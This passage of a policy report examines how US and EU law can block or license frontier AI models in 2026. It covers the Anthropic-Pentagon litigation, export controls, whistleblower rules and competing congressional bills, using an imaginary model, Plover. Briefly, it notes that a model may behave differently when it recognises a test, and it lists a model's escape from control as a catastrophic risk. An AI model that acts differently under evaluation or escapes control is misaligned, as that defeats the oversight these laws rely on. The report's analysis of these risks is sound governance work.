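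The D.C. Circuit had been reluctant to interfere from the start. In April it refused to suspend the other designation, after weighing one company's financial losses against the danger of judges managing military technology during a war. In September the majority upheld it. The 2018 law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product so that it stops working as intended, and the majority decided this requires no bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had no remote off switch for the Pentagon's copies, but it trained each new version and could change how Claude behaved.

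The majority also rejected the free-speech claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on AI safety. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She pointed out that "manipulate" appears in the law beside words like "sabotage", and concluded that it means deliberate subversion. She did not think the law covered a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

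Henderson's reading is the better safeguard. Every AI developer retrains its models, so under the majority's definition almost any of them could count as a supply chain risk once it disagreed with the Pentagon. Anthropic argues similarly in its request for a rehearing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)).

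Joel Thayer, of the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, filed a brief supporting the Pentagon. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he accepts that national security should not end judicial review, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but it does not explain why contractors should have had to stop all other business with Anthropic.

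The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, so both rulings can stand. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that, for now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work. The rehearing request was still pending in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

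### Why export orders are harder to challenge

Lin relied partly on the Administrative Procedure Act, a general law that lets American courts cancel an agency's decision if it is arbitrary or the agency skipped a required step. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export-control decisions from that law. A company that received a letter like the one Anthropic got in June could not use the Administrative Procedure Act to argue in court that the evidence was too weak.

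Earlier export laws contained a similar exemption. The usual justification is that these decisions depend on secret intelligence and diplomacy, which judges are poorly placed to assess, and that officials must act before the goods leave the country. This reasoning makes more sense for a shipment of missile parts than for a chatbot the public already uses.

Courts can still hear constitutional claims. In Webster v. Doe (1988), a case about a dismissed CIA employee, the Supreme Court held that Congress must be very clear if it wants to stop courts from hearing such claims. A company could therefore argue that an export order punished it for its speech, or took away its business without fair notice and a chance to respond.

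It could also argue that the official acted entirely outside the law, which was the basis of Legion LegalTech's abandoned lawsuit over Fable 5. Such claims rarely succeed. In 2025 the Supreme Court compared them to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate last-minute long throw in American football.

Suppose the commerce secretary bars foreigners from using a company's AI model a week after the company's chief executive criticises him on television. The company probably couldn't get a judge to decide whether the model's safeguards were good enough. It could argue that the ban was retaliation, but it would need evidence of the secretary's motive. Anthropic had such evidence against the Pentagon because officials had attacked it publicly, but a secretary who avoided public attacks would be harder to challenge.

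### Is blocking a model censorship?

A prior restraint is an order that stops expression before it reaches an audience, and American courts presume such orders are unconstitutional. In 1971, for example, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

People use AI models to write and to get information, so an official who can block a model may also be able to influence its output. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, argues that this makes the risk of retaliation particularly high. In October, *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londoño, 2026) warned that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and endangers protected expression. If a model's output is speech, one could easily argue that banning the model's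 release is a prior restraint.

The best precedent comes from the 1990s, when Americans needed a licence to export encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish his own code, sued. In 1999 a federal appeals panel agreed that the rules were a prior restraint on speech, because officials had almost unlimited discretion, no firm deadline and no adequate court review. The June letter to Anthropic had similar faults. But the court withdrew the Bernstein ruling so that more judges could hear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before they ruled.

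The reply is that the government can regulate what a program does without regulating what it expresses. In 2001 another appeals court upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. It accepted that code can be speech but treated the order as aimed at the program's function. An order to stop Plover from producing working attacks on hospital networks would fit this reasoning well, because the danger would not depend on persuading anyone.

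This defence is much weaker when officials shut down a whole model, because users also lose its help with essays, political research and everything else. It would fail if officials demanded different answers about politics. Courts have yet to decide how much of a model's output is speech, but whatever they decide, the safest order would be narrow, with published reasons and a quick appeal.

### Secret criteria and favourites

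The Center for American Progress points out that officials running the voluntary framework could secretly make the Republican Party's national committee, but not the Democratic Party's, a "trusted partner" with early access to a powerful new model before an election. They could also hold back one company's model while letting through a model from a rival in which the president or his family had invested. There is no public evidence that either has happened, but secrecy would make either hard to discover.

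Londoño also objects that nobody outside the process knows what made Fable 5 too dangerous or what made it safe again. He dislikes the idea of an FDA-style AI regulator but thinks the current arrangement may be worse, since a formal approval system would at least have to give public reasons and allow appeals. A libertarian and a progressive think tank make nearly the same complaint. According to Rozenshtein, days before the June order even Amodei asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", though he wants the government to be able to block dangerous models.

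Several senators have written to the administration asking for information about the unpublished framework. Officials do not have to answer such letters. A congressional committee can issue a subpoena, but this normally needs the support of its chair or a majority of its members, and the president's party controlled both chambers throughout 2026.

Anyone can ask the Commerce Department for a document under the Freedom of Information Act and sue if it refuses. But agencies can withhold classified material and trade secrets, which probably make up much of this framework.

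### Who can make a regulator act?

A regulator can also fail to use its power, and in the United States it is very hard to sue a regulator for not acting. In Heckler v. Chaney (1985), prisoners facing execution asked the FDA to stop states from using drugs that it had not approved for executions. The FDA declined, and the Supreme Court ruled that judges should generally not review an agency's decision not to enforce the law, because an agency has to choose how to use its limited staff.

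Citizens can generally sue to make an official act only when the law requires a specific action. The commerce secretary may restrict an export but usually doesn't have to, so a citizen worried about a dangerous model usually couldn't force a restriction through the courts. Californians cannot sue to make a developer follow its safety plan either, because only the state's attorney general can seek fines under SB 53.

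Congress can put pressure on officials by questioning them. In July a House committee questioned Jeffrey Kessler about the export order. It could also have asked why he had not acted against another model, but a committee cannot order him to act. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to be able to override restrictions on models. Under a 1983 Supreme Court decision, both chambers would have to pass such an override and send it to the president, who could veto it.

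Under Article 85 of the EU's AI Act, any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act can complain to a national market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act sets no deadline for a response and does not guarantee the complainant a decision.

Under the Act, only companies that build their own systems on general-purpose models have a formal right to complain to the AI Office about those models. Other people can use the Office's complaint channel, but they have even less power to insist on an answer.

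Under SB 53, members of the public can report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. The office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public. From 2027 it must also publish an anonymised summary each year. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project, accepts reports of a much wider range of harms. It has no power over companies, but repeated reports of similar harms can help journalists and regulators decide what to investigate.

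### Protection for people who speak up

The most useful warnings may come from staff, since outsiders rarely see a model before its release. But speaking up can cost staff money. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees could lose their vested shares under their exit agreements if they criticised the company.

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A large developer cannot punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The developer must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. SB 53 would not protect an engineer who works on making the model faster, even if that engineer saw the same danger. Other California laws protect employees who report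 lawbreaking, but releasing a dangerous model may be legal.

The EU rules cover more people, including contractors, job applicants and former staff. Since 2 August 2026, the Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. Authorities generally have three months, or six in some cases, to tell whistleblowers what they have done about a report. Whistleblowers can also go to the press if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. The breach requirement still limits this protection, because a model can be dangerous without clearly violating the Act.

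In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect employees and contractors throughout the United States who report dangers as well as violations. The bill would bar companies from making people sign away their rights. Congress is not known to have passed it. Since Anthropic became a listed company in November, its staff have had some protection under securities law, but mainly for reporting that the company has misled investors.

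### Letters from employees

Employees can also speak publicly as a group. On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 people who work at AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They asked for the means to slow down but did not call for an immediate halt to any model. Staff of OpenAI and Google had already filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their employers' competitor, in its case against the Pentagon.

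Such letters can work because companies need their engineers. In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, and Google let the contract expire. But Google could have refused, and the Pentagon could find other suppliers. Similarly, if employees persuaded a developer to withhold a frontier model, any willing rival could still release something similar.

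### Consultations, assemblies and polls

Public consultation lets people comment before officials decide. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part in drafting the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and the White House received more than 10,000 comments on its 2025 AI Action Plan. The voluntary framework had no comparable public consultation. The export law's exemption also means the Commerce Department usually doesn't have to consult the public before issuing a rule.

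A citizens' assembly is a randomly selected group that hears from experts, debates and makes recommendations. Ireland's assembly recommended ending the country's near-total ban on abortion, and voters did so in a 2018 referendum. In 2024 Belgium brought together 60 randomly selected people to discuss the future of AI in Europe. Companies have tried something similar, and in 2023 Anthropic used the views of about 1,000 Americans to write principles for an experimental version of Claude. Neither the Belgian panel nor Anthropic's exercise gave participants a vote on releasing a model.

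Polls find broad support for caution. The examples below come from Monmouth University, Gallup, the Future of Life Institute, and Britain's Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes.

| Poll | Sample | Question, in short | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth, January 2023 | 805 US adults | Should a federal agency regulate AI much as the FDA approves drugs and medical devices? | 55% in favour, 41% against |
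| Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes, late 2024 | 3,513 UK adults | How important is it that government or regulators can stop the use of an AI product that poses a risk of serious harm? | 88% important |
| Gallup, spring 2025 | 3,128 US adults | Keep rules on safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it quickly even with fewer rules? | 80% keep the rules, 9% develop quickly |
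| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 US adults | When should superhuman AI be developed? | 64% only once proven safe and controllable, or never |

The Future of Life Institute campaigns against building such AI, so its result calls for some caution, though Gallup's is consistent with it. All four polls predate the events of June 2026 and concern general principles. People who want regulators to have an off switch may feel differently when they lose a tool they use every day. The proposal closest to a licence had the least support, but Monmouth asked about it before most people had much experience with chatbots.

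### Influence without a right to decide

Voters can decide directly in places that allow ballot initiatives. In California, a proposed law creating a licence for frontier models could go to a statewide vote if it gathered enough signatures. The EU's procedure is weaker, because the European Commission must reply to an initiative signed by a million citizens but does not have to propose a law. Neither procedure is designed for quick decisions about whether a particular model may be released.

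European privacy law comes closest to giving an individual a right to a decision. A person who believes an AI company has misused their data can complain to a regulator, which must investigate as far as appropriate. If the regulator doesn't deal with the complaint or report on its progress within three months, the person can go to court. But the EU's highest court ruled in 2024 that a regulator does not have to impose a penalty or restriction for every breach it finds. A person can also force a ruling by suing, but only if they have a legal claim of their own and the case doesn't settle.

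No US, EU or British procedure lets a member of the public require officials to decide whether a frontier model may be deployed. Suppose a nurse in Sacramento learns that Plover can help people break into her hospital's network. She can report it to the Office of Emergency Services, write to the attorney general and call her member of Congress. A nurse in Lyon with the same concern can write to the AI Office. If Larkfield has broken no rule and nobody has yet attacked either hospital, all of these officials can lawfully read the warning and do nothing.

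## Should frontier AI need a licence, and what would the bills before Congress do?

A licensing requirement would make it unlawful to release a frontier model until an authority had approved it. By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which is law. Only one, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would create a licence. The FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act would rely on outside checks and a power to block dangerous models.

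The argument for a licence is strongest when a company cannot undo a release. Licensing is hardest to defend if it depends on a regulator certifying a general-purpose model as safe, because there is no agreed way to measure that.

### The case for asking first

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, made an influential early case for regulation. It described three problems: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a released model, and models can spread quickly through publication or theft. The paper called for safety standards, registration and a way to enforce the standards, possibly with licences. It warned that licences could be excessive for the models of 2023 but might become justified if models seriously threatened public safety. OpenAI has since released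 a model that it rates Critical for hacking, which makes that condition harder to dismiss.

The main reason to check a model before release is that some harm is permanent. Switching off Plover, Larkfield's imaginary model, would not help patients who had already died in an attack on their hospital. If Larkfield had published the weights, it could not prevent the next attack either. A licence is therefore easier to justify for publishing weights than for offering a hosted model to a few customers.

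A licence also makes the company produce the evidence. Only Larkfield knows how often Plover fails its tests, and it would have to show officials those results to get a licence. Officials who can only act after the fact first have to discover that something is wrong. The threat of damages is a poor substitute for a licence when a disaster could cost more than the company is worth.

A licence required only for release would not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during testing. To cover such cases, an authority would have to approve training runs or internal uses, which would intrude much further into a company's work.

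### The case against

A regulator's tests will sometimes be wrong. Suppose it examines 20 models a year, one of which is dangerous, and its tests flag 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. On average it would refuse 0.9 dangerous models and 1.9 safe ones a year, so about two-thirds of its refusals would be wrong. That could still be worthwhile if the dangerous model might kill thousands of people and a mistaken refusal delayed a company by a few weeks. It would be much harder to defend if each refusal lasted a year.

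Delay matters in this industry because new models arrive quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 five months later, so a ten-month review of Fable 5 would have ended after its successor was ready. Delay also keeps a model from people who would use it to find weaknesses in their own software.

Legislators who set a deadline for the regulator must also decide what happens if the regulator misses it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that would require the government's testers at CAISI to evaluate each model before release. CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI ran out of time. The institute concludes that this requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". If a missed deadline counted as a refusal instead, a slow agency could hold up every developer.

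Large companies might benefit from a licensing requirement because they can afford lawyers and testers that a start-up cannot. They also employ many of the people who understand frontier models, so they would strongly influence the standards. A law can exempt small companies from the most expensive duties, but exempting a dangerous model because its maker is small would defeat the purpose of licensing.

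Open-weight developers cannot offer to monitor their users or suspend those who misuse a model, so a strict authority might never approve a highly capable open-weight model. The universities and small companies that rely on such models would then have to use a few hosted services instead. But an open-weight model also cannot be withdrawn once released, which is the best reason to check it first. The disagreement depends largely on how much danger one more open-weight model adds when similar ones are already available.

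Officials with the power to refuse a model could use it for political reasons. China's approval tests, for example, cover how a chatbot answers questions about the political system. A US law could reduce this risk with published criteria, deadlines and appeals. Officials can already delay American models informally, without any of these protections, so the risk is a reason to draft a licensing law carefully rather than to keep the present arrangement.

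### Drugs, aircraft and reactors

Supporters of licensing often point to other dangerous industries. In each of these, regulators can measure something that has no close equivalent in AI.

The FDA approves a drug for a stated use after trials that compare patients who take it with patients who don't. If none of 3,000 patients who take the drug has a particular side effect, statisticians can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than about one patient in 1,000. If 3,000 test attacks on Plover all failed, that would be much weaker evidence of safety, because attackers keep trying prompts until one works and then share it. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test.

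Researchers can come closer to a drug trial by comparing how well people do a dangerous task with and without a model's help. Such a study can measure only one danger at a time, but Plover has thousands of uses. The FDA also aims to review a standard new drug application in about ten months, after a two-month initial screening. That wait is easier to accept for medicines, which stay in use for decades, than for a model that its maker expects to replace within months.

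When aircraft regulators examine a design, they require the wings to withstand one and a half times the greatest load expected in service, and a failure that would destroy the aircraft should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can estimate how often such a failure will occur from how often each part fails and what backups it has. They have no comparable method for a language model, because its abilities come from training and nobody can calculate its chance of failure from its weights.

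Aviation also shows the danger of relying on the manufacturer. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing staff do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and it certified the aircraft without fully understanding software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. An AI authority with few engineers would run the same risk if it accepted developers' accounts of their own tests.

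Nuclear licensing is closest to proposals for controlling training, because a company needs permission to build a reactor as well as to run it. Regulators can check the design against known physics and estimate how often an accident would damage the core. A usual benchmark is less than once in 10,000 years of operation. AI developers can predict fairly well how a larger training run will improve a model's general performance, but not which dangerous abilities the model will have. An authority would therefore have to approve or refuse a training run without knowing much about the resulting model.

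An AI authority could still copy a narrower part of these systems by approving a deployment under stated conditions instead of declaring a model safe. For example, it could let 50 named hospitals use Plover with its hacking abilities blocked, and require Larkfield to apply again before publishing the weights. The authority could check those conditions more easily than estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

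### How the FRONTIER Act came about

Congress had proposals for compulsory testing before the events of 2026. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would have required developers of the largest models to submit them to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

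The FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released that draft in early June 2026. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support overriding state AI laws. The Institute for Law & AI reports that Trahan agreed to work on the bill because of Claude Mythos's hacking abilities.

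The 269-page draft also covered subjects such as jobs and education. It would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed it.

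On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, with four other sponsors from both parties. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that this took seven weeks, which is fast for Congress. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that House leaders sent the bill to two committees.

### Licences for the inspectors

In its July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a licence for the organisations that inspect the largest developers, but not for any model.

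The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including the operations used in later substantial changes, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Duties increase with a developer's size, which the bill measures over the previous three years:

- Every frontier developer must publish a report by the time it releases a new model, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
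- A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development, must also publish a safety plan, follow it and pay for a yearly audit. It may not build or run a frontier model without registering, but the bill gives officials no express power to refuse a registration.
- A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending, must also hire a licensed inspector, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation.

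The yearly audit checks whether a company has followed its own plan. The licensed inspector has the harder job of judging whether the plan and the safeguards are good enough. It must report at least every six months and cover internal use as well as releases. It applies the standard that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill does not explain how to make that comparison, for example between a faster search for new drugs and a small chance of a pandemic.

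If the inspector finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, but it cannot stop a release itself. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from control.

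### Emergency orders

The commerce secretary could order restrictions on a frontier model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The order could apply to a developer of any size, and it could cover only certain users or a model without certain safeguards.

The secretary would start with a provisional order, which would need only a preliminary determination. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, at which the secretary would have to show "adequate evidence". A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would need written findings and would last 90 days, but the secretary could renew it by making a new finding each time. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to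 prison for up to ten years.

No court could review the evidence for a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one. A judge in Washington could then overturn the final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful. The bill preserves claims that the emergency power is unconstitutional, but it is less clear whether a company could challenge a particular order early as retaliation. The export restrictions on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days in June, and an order of that length would end before any judge could consider the evidence.

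In most other ways the bill would improve on the June directive. The secretary would have to give the company reasons, tell Congress within three days and state what would end the order. Final orders would be public. The bill would also make these orders the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But a secretary could argue that an export restriction had another basis, such as the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, which was one of the reasons given in June.

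The July text would override new state obligations on AI developers concerning frontier transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Much of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act covers these subjects, but the bill doesn't specify whether "new" obligations include those already in force. States could still enforce general laws and protect children.

Trahan's revision, released in November, changed this. It sets a federal minimum that states can exceed and adds AI that improves itself to the list of catastrophic risks, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that the revision is still the least prescriptive of the three proposals and sets no binding federal safety standards.

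### The MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts

Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. It would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and require approval before an advanced model is released. Hashim, Irwin and Ford say this would put the Trump administration's current practice into law. That practice is now less strict than the bill, since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September with no visible sign of government approval.

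In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, in September, Schiff called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and wanted a law requiring every company to have them. Monitors would help with a licensing authority's biggest problem, having to decide mainly on evidence the applicant chose.

The SAFE AI Act comes from Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. They published an outline on 19 November and had turned it into a discussion draft by early December. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the act would require safety plans and incident reports, and would give the government emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

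According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That could help a company like Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI and did nothing to cause the attack. Most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months, a long time for an industry that replaces its models several times a year.

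### Anthropic's bill and Amodei's plan

On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Anthropic called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

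Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for more. In September he published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and OpenAI also pledged to do so, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and a government power to block risky training. He also suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is used to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

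The waiting period addresses a danger that a licence for public release would not cover. If a company uses a new model to design its successor, it may have a much more capable model before the public has seen the first. Waiting would give evaluators time to study the first model, but the waiting period would work only if they could see how the company was using that model internally.

The table compares the four proposed laws.

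| | Who could stop a model | Approval first, or a block? | What the government must show | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary, in the July text | Block | An imminent catastrophic risk, in the July text | July text overrides some; November revision lets states go further |
| MONITOR Act | A new Commerce Department regulator | Approval | Nothing, if it has not approved the model | States can go further |
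| SAFE AI Act | The federal government | Block | A serious and immediate danger | States can go further |
| Anthropic's draft | A court, at the government's request | Block | An imminent catastrophic risk | Overrides some |

### A danger found two weeks before launch

Suppose Larkfield has grown into a "very large" developer and plans to release Plover on 15 March 2027. On 1 March, its outside inspector finds that Plover can shut down a whole hospital chain's computers without human help. What happens next depends on which bill has become law.

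Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the inspector must tell the commerce secretary by 4 March if it considers the risk imminent and catastrophic. The secretary can then order Larkfield to hold Plover back. The secretary needs only a preliminary determination at this point and could easily act before the launch, although Larkfield might reply that an attack would not seriously injure 50 people because hospitals have backup procedures.

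If the secretary issues the order on 8 March, Larkfield has until 18 March to request a hearing. The order lapses on 22 April unless a final order replaces it. Larkfield might therefore have to wait more than six weeks to challenge the evidence in court. If the secretary does nothing, Larkfield can release Plover on 15 March despite the inspector's warning. It would have 30 days after receiving a regular inspection report to publish a summary, so the public might not learn of the finding until 31 March.

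Under the MONITOR Act, Larkfield could not release Plover until the regulator approved it, so the regulator would not have to prove an imminent danger or act by 15 March to keep it off the market. If the inspector was wrong, Larkfield would have to persuade the regulator of that before launching.

Under Anthropic's draft, government lawyers would have two weeks to persuade a judge. That is possible, since an American court took only days to block one man's ChatGPT account in 2026. But the evidence about Plover would be much more technical, and Larkfield would have more to lose. If the judge had not ruled by 15 March, Larkfield could release the model.

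The MONITOR Act would protect the public best if officials were slow or distracted. Larkfield would be safest from a mistaken or politically motivated order under Anthropic's draft. The FRONTIER Act allows a fast halt on limited evidence, but only if the commerce secretary wants one.

### Too strong, or too weak?

David Sacks, the White House adviser, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), meaning that a leading company was asking for rules that would serve its own interests. Anthropic would benefit from rules that it can afford and its rivals cannot. But the July text of the FRONTIER Act reserves its most expensive duties for companies with billions of dollars in revenue, so such a law need not keep start-ups out.

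Safety advocates have the opposite complaint about Anthropic's draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and says it arguably makes dangerous releases harder to prevent than they are now. In June the Commerce Department took two models offline without going to court, so a law that allowed only court-ordered halts would leave officials with less power. Anthropic could reply that the June order showed why a judge should be involved. That is a good argument for quick court review, but requiring a ruling before any halt gives too little protection against a danger that could cause harm within days.

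The draft also suggests that capture can produce weak rules as well as the strict ones Sacks describes. A company may benefit most from a weak federal law that overrides state laws.

The FRONTIER Act has been received more warmly. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes independent audits of AI companies, called it the "strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. Purser had been concerned about the earlier draft and welcomed the new version's narrower limits on state laws. AVERI would naturally favour a bill built around audits, but other policy experts also considered it an improvement.

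The July text still has several weaknesses. Officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so the law would not cover a dangerous model trained with fewer operations. Developers would choose their own inspectors, who would have a commercial reason to be lenient. The government could withdraw a lenient inspector's licence, but people harmed by a model could sue its inspector only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. The Institute for Security and Technology suggested in June that government assessments could be faster and more independent than private ones while there were only about five frontier developers.

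*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* also points out that the commerce secretary would appoint, without the Senate's approval, the official who writes the detailed rules. The Senate confirms the department's other under secretaries. Skipping Senate confirmation would weaken Congress's control over the person who licenses the inspectors and decides what companies' safety plans must contain.

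Open-weight developers have the most to fear from the SAFE AI Act's liability rule. A company that hosts its own model can watch for unintended behaviour and stop it, but a developer that publishes its model would find it hard to insure against everything the model might do on thousands of other people's computers. Congress could limit liability to behaviour that the developer should have found before publication, or excuse the developer when someone else had removed the safeguards. A complete exemption would be harder to justify, because a victim may be unable to identify who was running the model.

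The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would affect these developers less than they might seem to. An order would normally cover modified versions of a model, but would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone working with them who knew of the order. Someone with no ties to them who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them.

### Can any of this pass?

Congress has made little recent progress on AI legislation. By mid-September, members had introduced dozens of bills to regulate or support AI (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). They ranged from Senator John Kennedy's kill switch bill to Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence, but senators did not expect any of them to advance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Republican senators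 blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills in September, according to Lau and colleagues.

Senate negotiators were also working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In October, a reported bill from John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar still appeared far from a deal. Democrats feared that Republicans would try to rush through their own bill after the November election, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*).

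The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then will lapse. Sponsors can introduce their bills again, but the committees will have to start over. President Trump, who opposed federal legislation on frontier AI in September, can veto bills until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. A licensing law would therefore probably need his support or many Republican votes. The FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act each have at least one Republican sponsor, which gives them a better chance than a bill backed only by Democrats.

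The proposals have nevertheless moved closer together. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, as even the main bipartisan draft would have done in June. The administration is also moving towards outside checks without waiting for Congress. Its Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

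California may act sooner than Congress. In November it proposed emergency shutdown powers and independent monitors inside AI companies. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would probably have overridden the monitoring proposal, because that text covers outside assessment, but perhaps not the shutdown powers, which are not among the subjects it lists. Trahan's revision would allow both.
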